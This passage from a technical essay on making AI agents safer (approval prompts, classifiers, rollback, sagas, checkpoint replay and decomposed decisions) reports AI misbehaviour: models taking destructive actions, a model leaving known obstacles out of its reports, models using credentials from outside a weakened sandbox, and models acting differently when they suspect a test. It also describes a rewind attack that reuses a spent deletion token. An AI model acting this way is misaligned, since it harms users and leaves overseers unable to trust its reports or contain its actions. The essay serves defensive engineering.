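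These results do not show that the rule prevents all attacks. The 29 attacks exclude 18 of the 47 successful attacks recorded in the benchmarks, because Waghmare and Sufi could not link those 18 to one action. The runs had also finished before the test, so nobody refused anything and no agent could try another route. Most importantly, a prompt only helps if the person reading it says no. If reviewers performed like Anthropic's testers, they would stop about four of the 29 attacks.

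Both rules also interrupt a lot of ordinary work. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt under the stricter rule, and 118 under the simpler one.

### An example with 1,000 calls

Suppose that eight of the refund agent's 1,000 daily calls (700 reads, 150 edits, 100 refunds and 50 emails) are dangerous: two edits, three refunds and three emails. A person catches 13.6% of the dangerous calls they review, or 5% when tired. A classifier catches 89%, or 83% in harder cases, and blocks 0.4% of harmless calls. These rates come from different tests on programming tasks, so the results only illustrate how the quantities interact.

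| Rule | Interruptions | Expected misses, higher catch rate | Expected misses, lower catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| A person approves every call | 1,000 prompts | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| A person approves every change | 300 prompts | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| A person approves refunds and emails | 150 prompts | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| A classifier checks every call | About 11 blocks | 0.9 | 1.4 |

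Asking a person to approve reads adds 700 prompts and catches nothing. Dropping the prompts for edits lets two dangerous calls through unseen, but it may be worthwhile if it keeps people alert. If the shop divided the remaining 150 prompts among enough employees to keep their catch rate at 17%, an expected 7.0 dangerous calls would get through, compared with 7.6 if one tired employee faced all 1,000 prompts.

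If the overlap matched Anthropic's study, having a person approve every change in addition to the classifier would catch only one more dangerous call about every 22 days, and that person would have to answer nearly 300 prompts a day. The shop would do better to reserve human review for a few kinds of call where an employee knows something the classifier does not.

### Models that propose fewer destructive actions

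The number of misses also depends on how many dangerous calls the model proposes. AI developers measure this before a release and report the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 includes separate tests of accidental data destruction and of whether the model asks users for confirmation when it operates a computer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or causing data loss. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for higher-severity misaligned behaviour, a category that covers more than destructive actions.

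According to the OpenAI summary that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer GPT-6.2 models performed similarly to Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. These omissions could mislead a reviewer who relies on the agent's report to decide whether to merge its work.

Anthropic makes a similar claim in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which describes the model as much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic has also tested whether its models stay inside a sandbox, an environment meant to confine the agent. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios. The sandbox was deliberately weakened, and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping it. Mythos 5.2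 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. These figures don't measure destructive actions, but the PocketOS deletion began when an agent used a credential it had found outside its task.

These results are useful for choosing between models, but a shop can't use them to predict how many dangerous calls its own agent will make. The tests deliberately include difficult situations, and the developers designed and ran most of them. The models may also behave differently when their input looks like a test. Compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often said it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI similarly cautions that observing no failures does not prove Astra is reliable in other settings.

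### Between the check and the execution

A correct approval can still produce a wrong action if the world changes before the action runs. Suppose the refund agent proposes a £40 refund at 2 p.m. and an employee approves it at 4 p.m., but a colleague issued the same refund by phone at 3 p.m. The request accurately described the refund, but its order record was out of date, so the customer gets £80. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The risk grows with the delay, so a long approval queue makes the refund agent less safe in this respect.

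The harness can let approvals expire, or reread the order just before it sends the refund request. Rereading leaves less time for another refund to arrive unnoticed, but one still could. If the payment company supports conditional requests, a safer method is to have it issue the refund only if nobody has refunded the order yet, and check this in the same operation that moves the money.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a related guard for restoring files. It restored the old version only if nobody had edited the file since the agent did, and it correctly left the file unchanged in all eight cases with a later edit. But they made the changes one after another, so they did not test what happens when someone edits the file between the guard's check and its write.

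An action can also change after approval. An employee may approve a command that runs a script, and the agent may then edit the script so that the same command does something else. To prevent this, the harness can save, at the time of approval, a fingerprint of the command and of every file it uses, and refuse to run the command if any of them no longer match.

Some commands can be harmless or destructive depending on the state of the code. For example, the Git command "git reset --hard" discards any uncommitted changes, so it may delete nothing or an afternoon's work. Anthropic now gives its classifier the current state of the code before such a command runs. A person who sees only the command in a prompt has to know that state or look it up.

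A dry run can mislead because it uses the data as they are at that moment and leaves out some real effects. For example, a provisional deletion may correctly report that it would remove one customer record, but the real deletion may also trigger an automatic farewell email. A payment company's test mode may accept a refund that fails in practice because the customer has closed her account. Tests on a staging copy can also mislead if the copy is much smaller than the original. A change that takes a second on 100 test orders might lock a table of ten million real ones for an hour, preventing the shop from taking new orders.

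## Undoing a decision after it has taken effect

Some bad decisions get past every check, and some decisions turn out to be wrong only after they have taken effect. To recover, the shop can restore a saved copy, run the exact inverse of each action, or offset each action with a new one. In practice, most recoveries combine these methods.

### Checkpoints, inverses and sagas

The harness restores a checkpoint by writing the saved copy back, which recovers only the state included in that copy. Checkpoints also take time and storage. Tallam (2026) notes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that saving an agent's state takes more resources as its context grows, and favours saving only what has changed since the previous checkpoint.

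The harness can record the command that would reverse each action instead of copying everything. To undo the run, it executes these commands starting with the newest. Suppose an agent raises a price from £40 to £45 and later to £50. The recorded inverses are "set to £40" for the first change and "set to £45" for the second. Running the newest inverse first returns the price to £40, whereas running the oldest first would leave it at £45.

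The pattern for compensable actions is the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987. A long task is split into steps T1, T2, …, Tn, and each step Ti has a compensating step Ci. If step Tj fails, the system runs C(j−1), …, C2, C1. The failed step needs no compensation because each step either takes effect completely or not at all. Unlike an ordinary database transaction, a saga lets other people see half-finished work, and they may act on it before the compensations run.

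*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to a group of language-model agents that book a trip. The steps are a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order. SagaLLM also records how the bookings depend on each other, so that it can work out which ones a failure affects. It saves the inputs, results and reasoning behind each booking, because the agent that made the booking may no longer have the details when the system needs to cancel it.

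Chang and Geng formally require a failed task to end in its original state. But their own compensation for a flight booking is to cancel it for a fee, so the traveller ends up with no bookings and less money than before.

Chang and Geng's experiments, run in March 2025, used planning problems. In one, a family has to sit down to Thanksgiving dinner at 6 p.m., and the father's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's revised plan broke four constraints stated in its input. It left the oven unattended, allowed only half an hour for the hour-long drive to the airport, cut the time for side dishes and moved dinner to 6:30. SagaLLM stores everyone's location and the constraints outside the model, returns to the last saved state, and has two small agents check the new plan. Chang and Geng report significant improvements in consistency over the models alone. But undoing a step in the dinner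 problem only meant deleting entries from a schedule, and no outside party, such as an airline, had to accept a cancellation, so the result supports keeping constraints outside the model more than it supports the compensations.

### How far to roll back

A saga starts its compensations when a step fails. An agent's steps may all succeed and still be wrong, because the user has changed the instructions or noticed a mistake. Someone then has to decide how much of the run to undo. Zhai and colleagues propose an algorithm that rolls back to the earliest conflict:

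1. Go through the run from the beginning. At each compensable or irreversible action, ask a language model whether the action still fits the revised instructions, and stop at the first one that does not.
2. Set the rollback point just before that action. If every action fits, keep the whole run.
3. Go through all the actions after the rollback point. Run the inverse of each reversible action and the compensation for each compensable one, and call a fallback procedure for each irreversible one.
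4. Cut the agent's context back to the rollback point and have the agent plan the rest of the task from the current world state.

Their argument that this is the best rollback point rests on three assumptions:

- The part of the run that the agent keeps is compatible with the new instructions if and only if all its compensable and irreversible actions are.
- Rolling back further never lowers the total cost of compensation.
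- Rolling back further never lowers the amount of wasted work.

Suppose the first conflict is action 9. The first assumption requires the rollback point to be action 8 or earlier. The other two imply that no earlier point costs less than action 8, so action 8 is the best choice. Zhai and colleagues also call it the only best choice, but that doesn't follow, because the assumptions allow two points to cost the same. The second assumption would fail if, for example, a travel company charged less to cancel a whole trip than to cancel part of it. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge this exception and say it does not arise in their benchmark.

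The proof also covers only recoveries that undo everything after some point. If an agent sends a wrong email at step 9 and books a train at step 10, the algorithm cancels the train as well, even if the booking is still useful. With a record of dependencies like SagaLLM's, a harness could correct the email and keep the booking. This selective repair may be better than the best rollback the algorithm can find.

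### The StreamBench experiment

Zhai and colleagues tested the algorithm on StreamBench, their set of simulated tasks in event planning, travel and publishing. The main experiment had 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, divided equally among seven methods for handling a revision. A second instance of the model scored each outcome from 1 to 5 after inspecting the emails, bookings and payments in the simulation. The table shows five of the seven methods.

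| Response to the revision | Quality | Discarded steps | Total steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew the revision from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77,100 |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116,600 |
| Continue without rolling back | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110,000 |

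A full restart discarded 14.6 times as many steps as the algorithm, with no clear difference in quality. The algorithm took only 9% fewer steps in total and used 17% more tokens, so a company that pays by the token might find the restart cheaper. But the restart ran more compensations, undoing 3.44 actions per run compared with the algorithm's 0.78, and with real suppliers that difference could matter more than the tokens.

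The benchmark's design also favours the algorithm. The revision always arrives immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action and contradicts that action, so there is usually only one step to undo. In a separate test, Zhai and colleagues replaced the model with a scripted stand-in and varied when the revision arrived. When it came after all the compensable and irreversible actions, the algorithm discarded 2.10 steps, while restarting discarded 7.67, or 3.7 times as many.

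Weaker agents gained less. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60 runs per method, the algorithm scored 2.07, compared with 2.48 for a full restart and 2.08 for ignoring the revision. The rollback saved as much work with this model, but the agent then often failed to make a good new plan.

### A conflict that the scan misses

The algorithm's first step checks only compensable and irreversible actions, so it misses reversible actions that also conflict with the new instructions. Suppose the refund agent reads an order, marks the order record "refund only, do not send a replacement", refunds £40 and emails the customer. The shop then learns that she wants a new kettle instead. The first step skips the edit to the order record because it is reversible, and stops at the refund. The harness charges the £40 back and sends a correction, but the order record the warehouse uses is still marked "do not send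 a replacement".

The agent may notice the problem, since its context still includes the edit, but the algorithm does not require it to check. Zhai and colleagues concede that their first assumption is an approximation that holds when earlier reversible actions do not limit what the agent can do next. Here the edit does limit it. The omission also conflicts with their account of costs, in which the agent undoes an incompatible reversible action by running its inverse.

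If a run contains only read-only and reversible actions, the scan can never find a conflict, so the algorithm should perform the same as continuing without a rollback. On StreamBench tasks with only such tools, both scored 3.70. A full restart scored 3.93, but the difference could be due to chance.

Checking every action that changes the world would fix this. The scan would then stop at the edit, and the optimality argument would still hold if its first assumption were widened to cover reversible actions. However, each reversible action would need an extra model call, and an early conflict over something trivial could force the agent to discard a lot of good work. The harness could instead keep the original rollback point and reverse the edit separately, provided that nothing it keeps depends on the edit.

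The third step, as published, has a simpler flaw because it undoes actions from oldest to newest, which would leave the price in the earlier example at £45. The optimality proof doesn't rule out this error because it covers how far to roll back, not the order in which actions are undone. Running the loop backwards, so that it undoes the newest action first, fixes the problem.

### Undoing a refund after the email has gone out

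Suppose the refund agent mistypes an order number. It reads the wrong order, marks it refunded, sends £40 to the wrong customer and emails her to confirm. An employee notices an hour later.

| Action, newest first | How the shop can undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Email the customer | Send a correction | She has read the first email and knows anything private that it contained |
| Refund £40 | Charge her £40, if the shop has the right to | Two extra entries on her statement and perhaps a fee, or the full £40 loss if the charge fails |
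| Edit the order record | Write back the old version, if nobody has changed the record since | An entry in the edit history |
| Read the order | Nothing to undo | The order details in the agent's context, until the harness removes them |

Undoing the steps in strict reverse order would send the correction email before the charge. If that email says the shop has taken the money back and the charge then fails, the customer will have received two false emails. The shop can write to her first to explain the mistake or ask permission, but it should confirm the charge only after it has gone through. Meanwhile, the customer with the cracked kettle is still waiting for her refund.

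The shop must also decide whether the agent should be allowed to make the charge. Tallam proposes that any policy that permits an action should also permit its compensation. That makes recovery faster, but it would let this shop's refund agent take money from customers. Many shops would rather have an employee make that charge, even if it takes longer.

### Inverses that fail in practice

An action can have an inverse in theory and still be hard to undo safely, especially when someone else has since worked on the same data. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files, Git and the database program SQLite. In the file tests, an agent edited a text file, a second writer sometimes edited it afterwards, and the harness then tried to remove the agent's edit.

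Restoring a snapshot of the whole file worked in all four cases with no later edit, but it erased the second writer's work in all eight cases where there was one. A three-way merge avoided this loss by comparing the saved original, the agent's version and the current file to work out who changed what. In all four cases where the later edit was in a different paragraph, the merge removed the agent's change and kept the other writer's. In all four cases where both edits were on the same line, it left the file alone for a person to sort out.

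The Git tests revealed two problems with the standard undo command, a "soft reset" to the previous commit. First, the command lost the merge record mentioned earlier, which Git keeps in three small marker files. A developer who looked only at the project's own files would think the undo had worked. Second, when a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, because it went back one commit from the newest.

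In SQLite, deleting a table that the agent created does not always return the database to its original state. If the table numbers its rows automatically, SQLite also creates an internal table to keep count, and that table stays behind. The leftover table was empty and probably harmless. In another case, a different user had added a row to the agent's new table, and deleting the table restored the database's original state exactly but destroyed that user's row. A test that only compared the database with its earlier state would have counted this as a success.

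SQLite's rollback command could not undo an ordinary update, because the tool had already committed the change before it returned. The update could be undone by saving the old value beforehand and writing it back only if the row still held the agent's value. This preserved later changes to other rows. If someone had changed the same row, the write-back did nothing.

Each Git and SQLite scenario had only two variants, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to probe specific claims. The results therefore show that these failures can happen but do not measure how often. They also suggest that a recovery test needs to check separately that the mistake is gone and that everybody else's later work is still there.

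### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Restoring an agent's own state carries a different danger. Payment companies usually guard against repeated requests by having the caller attach a unique reference. If a second request arrives with the same reference, the company doesn't pay again. This works well for ordinary programs, which can save the reference and send an identical request after a crash.

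When a harness restores an agent to an earlier checkpoint, the language model writes its request again, and the new request may differ from the first. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob and then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The harness restores the checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent, which has no memory of paying, generates a new reference and pays again. Because the references differ, the bank treats the payments as two legitimate transfers. Setting the model's randomness to zero does not reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

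They tested the attack on Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without one did. Ten runs with one model can't show how common the problem is, especially as the checkpoint always came just before the payment. But user reports suggest that it also occurs in real use. Zheng and colleagues found complaints about repeated or unreversed tool effects for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including duplicate emails from CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n.

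Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also give it back a permission it has already used. In another of their examples, a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data, and the agent receives a token that is valid for one deletion. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment when it still held the token and tells it to delete Bob's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used tokens.

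The proposed defence is a log of effects that have already left the system. ACRFence would sit between the agent and its tools and record each irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log:

- If the call means the same as a recorded one, apart from details such as the reference or the time, ACRFence returns the old response and does not run the call again.
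- If the call differs in substance, for example by naming another recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run.
- If the call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence tells the agent so before the attempt.

Zheng and colleagues had not yet built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be misled by an attack. A customer owed two separate £40 refunds is a hard case. For payments, a shop could avoid relying on a model's judgment by having the harness create the reference from the order number and the reason for the refund. The restored agent's request would then carry the same reference as the original, even if the model worded it differently. The shop would need a separate rule for orders that qualify for more than one refund.

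Other work from 2026 takes a similar approach. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a checkpoint system called Crab gives a restored agent cached responses to the actions it has already completed, so it doesn't repeat them. *Resume Means Resume* itself defines a formal contract for how an agent should resume, tests five frameworks against it, and provides a fix for the software that saves checkpoints.

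The log must survive both the crash and the restore. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) observes that several undo systems keep their recovery records in the same running program as the agent. It tested a harness built that way, which lost every session in which the test caused a fault.

A log also can't show whether a request took effect if the connection failed before the reply came back. The safest response is to ask the payment company whether the refund exists before trying again. *UndoBench* (2026) measures how agents cope with such faults by running each task once normally and once with a fault. In its main test, agents completed 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs, but recovered from the fault in only 1,124 of those 2,406 cases (47%). In a small scripted demonstration on two of the workflows, a query to the remote system confirmed that the change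 had gone through and prevented a needless retry in all 40 simulated cases. Because the query was scripted, the demonstration doesn't measure how often an agent would think to make it.

### Several systems and several agents

One task may change a file, a database row and an account at another company. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier and attaching it to every tool call, so that the harness can find everything the task changed. To abort the task, the harness would restore a snapshot where a system keeps versions and run a compensation where it does not.

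Undoing a decision is harder when agents work in parallel, because reverting one agent's changes must leave the others' intact. Cursor users have reported an undo that reverted the work of unrelated agents, according to Zheng and colleagues. *Tracking State Footprints* treats this as an open problem, along with when a harness should roll back and when it should let the agent repair the damage itself. Tallam suggests letting agents proceed and checking for conflicts afterwards, but does not work out the details.

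Research on rollback is still scarce. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any form of rollback. Those 27 include systems that only correct the agent's own memory and others that compensate for a half-finished task. Ding and colleagues say the figure almost certainly overstates how many can undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment.

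### Restore drills

The only way to know whether a recovery procedure works is to use it, preferably before an emergency. In a restore drill, the shop makes a deliberate mistake in a test account, runs the recovery and checks the result. The drill fails if the mistake remains, the recovery erased someone's later work, or the restored agent repeated a payment.

A run of successful drills lets a shop estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. If each recovery fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 4.9% when *p* = 1%. A shop that has completed 300 drills without a failure can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below about 1%. After 30 drills without a failure, the limit is about 10%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of drills. At a failure rate of 1%, a shop that reverses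 three mistaken refunds a day would still see a recovery fail about once a month.

The calculation applies only to the conditions the shop has drilled. Repeating one scripted case 300 times mostly confirms that the script gives the same result. The drills should vary as real incidents do, with a colleague's edit before the undo, a lost reply, an expired password or a second agent at work. PocketOS could have restored its database from backups 300 times without discovering that deleting the volume would also delete the backups, unless a drill had begun by deleting the volume.

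## Building a decision out of separate, checkable steps

A shop that reverses a mistaken refund still doesn't know why its agent issued it. One option is to reconstruct the reason afterwards. Another is to build the agent so that every refund has to pass through steps whose inputs and outputs anyone can read. The harness might run a short program like this one:

```
claim   = model("Which item is it, and what is wrong with it?", message)
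order   = look_up(order_number)
covered = model("Does the policy cover this fault?", policy, claim.fault)

if covered == "yes" and order.days_since_delivery <= 30 and not order.refunded:
    propose_refund(order.price)
```

The program calls the model twice. The first call reads the customer's message and returns the item (a kettle) and the fault (a cracked lid). The second call receives only the policy and the fault, and answers yes, no or unsure. Ordinary software looks up the order, applies the 30-day limit and proposes the refund.

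### Programs, separate calls, ledgers and concepts

A programmer can write such a plan once for all refunds, or a model can write a new one for each task before it reads the customer's message. Either way, the message can change the values in the program but not the order of the steps or the tools they use. Models may also be better at writing these programs than at carrying them out. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites a report that models that failed to work through a long puzzle could still write a Python function that solved it.

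Separating the model calls matters as much as the program. In an ordinary agent loop, each call's input includes everything that has happened so far. Here the second call's input leaves out the customer's remark about her large audience, so the remark cannot influence that call directly.

When several agents work on the same records, the system also has to check their decisions against each other. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes Agentic Redux, a design in which agents can propose changes but not make them. Each agent can read only its own part of the data. A "meta-agent", a plain software checklist, can read all the data and tests each proposal against rules that must always hold. It then adds one entry to an append-only ledger, where existing entries can't be changed. The entry gives the new state if the proposal passed,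 or the rule it would have broken if it failed.

Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase fits the budget, but together they exceed it. The meta-agent approves whichever proposal comes first and refuses the other.

Sterling built the design for a less obvious case, the billing of drug tests in Arizona. The number of detailed tests the state programme covers depends on how long a patient has gone without a positive result. For example, a patient with more than 90 clear days has a detailed test on 23 March, and then a quick test on 26 March detects opioids. A billing agent with the old record would treat a second detailed test that day as covered, but the positive result has moved the patient to a tier that allows only one a week. The meta-agent has both records and refuses the claim.

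Sterling proves that if the rules hold at the start, they hold in every state the system reaches, whatever the agents propose. The proof covers the design but doesn't rule out bugs in the code that implements it, and the system will enforce even a badly written rule. The ledger explains only the ruling. For example, it can show that a claim broke the weekly limit, but not why the billing agent proposed it.

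A concept bottleneck model, a design best known from image recognition, applies the same idea inside a trained model. It first predicts concepts that people have named, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Given a knee X-ray, it might predict whether there are bone spurs and how narrow the joint is, then grade the arthritis from those two values. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that value and see whether the grade changes. But someone has to choose the concepts and label training examples with them, and the model loses any useful information the concepts leave out. The language models behind most agents are not built this way, but a harness can imitate the effect by having one call fill in a form and another decide from the form.

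### Why a visible output can be a real cause

The argument for all these designs is that if a step receives only the stated output of the previous one, nothing else from the earlier step can affect what follows. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, give a formal version. Let *Z* be the instruction, *X* the written reasoning and *Y* the answer. The process is faithful if

p(*y* | *z*, *x*) = p(*y* | *x*)

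Once we know the reasoning, the instruction gives us no further information about the answer. An ordinary model doesn't guarantee this, because it still has access to the instruction when it writes the answer, so the instruction can affect the answer without going through the reasoning. In the refund program, the customer's audience can affect the second call only by changing the description of the fault.

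The condition can hold even if the next step ignores what it receives. A model that approves every fault satisfies the equation, but it doesn't approve because of the cracked lid. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore distinguishes three properties: the reasoning should be enough to determine the answer, it should include everything in the prompt that matters to the answer, and the model should need it to reach the answer. Separate calls stop the prompt from affecting the answer directly, but the shop still has to vary the fault and check whether the second call's answer changes.

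Wang and colleagues try to get the same benefit within a single model call. They train the model on examples with altered reasoning, misleading instructions or no instruction, so that it learns to take its answer from the reasoning. They also block its direct access to the instruction while it writes the answer. Across three models and four benchmarks, the method improved their measures of faithfulness by an average of 37% over the strongest alternatives, with similar accuracy.

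However, the model computed its internal representation of the reasoning while the instruction was still visible, and that representation can hold information that the text does not. Wang and colleagues count this as part of the reasoning, but a person reading the text cannot see it. When they tested the stricter version, which removes the instruction and has the model answer from the text alone, both accuracy and faithfulness were lower. A harness with separate calls uses this stricter version, so it may have a similar drop in accuracy.

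### The question-decomposition experiments

An early test of separate calls came from Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They gave a model from the Claude 1.3 generation 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model answered in three ways:

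- With an ordinary chain of thought, it reasoned step by step and then answered.
- With decomposition in one call, it wrote subquestions, such as when each band formed, and answered them in the same context.
- With factored decomposition, it wrote the subquestions, answered each in a fresh context that did not contain the original question, and then combined the answers.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether the model relied on its reasoning by planting a mistake in one step, having the model continue from there, and checking whether the final answer changed. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned this suggestion in its reasoning, so any loss of accuracy indicated that the suggestion had influenced the answer without being acknowledged.

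| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one call | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Decomposing the question within one call made the model more sensitive to planted mistakes, but also easier to sway with a suggestion. The protection against the suggestion seems to come from isolating the calls rather than from the question-and-answer format. That protection was incomplete, probably because the calls that split the question and combined the answers could still see the original question. A different bias, in which the correct answer to every example was "A", had little effect on any of the three methods.

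Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought, though it still beat the 79.7% the model scored from examples without reasoning. These results come from one old model, and current models may behave differently. The planted-mistake test also exposes a drawback, since a model that relies on its stated steps will follow a wrong step to a wrong answer.

### A hundred steps at 99%

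Mistakes accumulate as a chain of steps gets longer. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. When the steps are separate, the harness can catch errors along the way by running the same small step several times and comparing the results.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, do this with a system called MAKER. For each step, it keeps asking the model until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

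1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99, the formula gives these results:

| Required lead (*k*) | One step correct | 100 steps all correct | 1,000,000 steps all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 99% | 37% | Practically 0% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 99.0% | Practically 0% |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 36% |
| 4 | 99.999999% | 99.9999% | 99.0% |

Requiring a lead of two votes takes about 2.04 votes per step on average, so the 100-step chain takes roughly 204 model calls instead of 100. The chain then succeeds 99% of the time instead of 37%. The lead needed for a given overall success rate grows logarithmically with the number of steps.

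Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In each call, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, received the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle, and returned one move and the new position. MAKER required a lead of three votes before accepting a move, and discarded responses that were too long or badly formatted because these were more often wrong. It completed the puzzle without an error.

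The result shows that a model can carry out a very long procedure reliably, but it doesn't show that a model could have devised the procedure. People supplied the strategy and defined what counted as a step. As Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, a few lines of ordinary code can solve this puzzle, so solving it is useful only as a test of reliability.

### Votes that are wrong together

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so that one wrong vote doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a similar voting system, states this assumption and justifies it by the use of different random seeds. But a new seed only changes which words the model randomly picks. If the refund policy doesn't say whether a lid that cracks on first use counts as damage in delivery, the model may misread it the same way every time.

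*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of voting. With *N* votes and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of independent votes is

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between votes is 0.3, ten votes are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 3.3. When a model is wrong more often than right on a step, voting makes it less accurate. For example, if it is right 40% of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes lowers its success on that step to 23%.

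MAKER's own results show some correlation between errors. In two runs over 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding suspicious responses reduced that number. One move took 18 rounds of voting.

Pushkin and Abbé found a puzzle in which this problem is much worse. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of *n* pieces must swap places along a line. o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few hard ones it was wrong more than half the time. With 11 pieces per block, voting raised its success rate from 14% to 76%. With 12, it succeeded in only 16% of attempts even with voting. A call given only the current position also cannot detect an earlier error, so one bad move ruins the whole attempt.

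Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, gives the model more context when the votes disagree. It predicts eight moves ahead, which can expose a contradiction, and combines predictions that started from different positions. The success rate with 12 pieces rose to 56%. Different models also failed on largely different moves, which suggests that a panel of different models would have less correlated errors. Pushkin and Abbé did not test MAKER's practice of discarding suspicious responses, which might have helped.

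Another approach is to compare reasons instead of counting votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a method that finds where several lines of reasoning diverge and has a model judge the evidence for each branch. This could recover a correct answer that only a minority reached, but it cannot help if every line contains the same mistake.

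### What splitting costs in accuracy

Splitting some tasks makes performance worse, even without correlated errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, giving both the same tools and computing budget. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into parts that agents can work on separately. On a planning task where each action constrained the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

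This seems to conflict with MAKER's success on a sequential puzzle. A likely explanation is that the position of the disks contains everything the next call needs, whereas Kim and colleagues' agents had to compress what they knew into messages and lost some of it. Splitting a decision therefore works best when each step's stated output includes everything the next step needs. Checking also matters, since errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked independently but only 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator that checked the results.

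The closest experiment to the refund agent is a pilot study of sales tax, *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026). Working out the VAT on a cross-border sale took five decisions: what the product is, which country's rules apply, what the rate is, whether an exemption applies, and whether the seller or the customer accounts for the tax. Santos kept the decisions, tools and checks fixed and varied how many separate model-based agents shared the decisions. Each decision produced a structured record that cited a rule, so Santos could score it against the correct answer.

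One worker that made all five decisions was right in 72% of cases, and five workers with one decision each were right in 77%. Two intermediate arrangements each reached 83%. The single worker's earliest errors tended to come in choosing the country, while the five narrow workers tended to go wrong at the last decision, which depends on all the others. With only 40 invented cases, each run five times, the intermediate arrangements' lead over the five workers did not meet the standard Santos had set in advance, so he reports it as a direction rather than a finding.

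Santos also inserted faults, and all the arrangements coped with a worker that timed out or a tool that failed. But a single false record in the correct format lowered accuracy in every arrangement, most of all in those that divided the work most finely. A worker with a narrow task often lacks the context to detect a false record. The best defence is to check the record against its source where there is one. The refund program therefore reads the delivery date from the order table instead of relying on a model to reproduce it.

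### What stays hidden between and inside the steps

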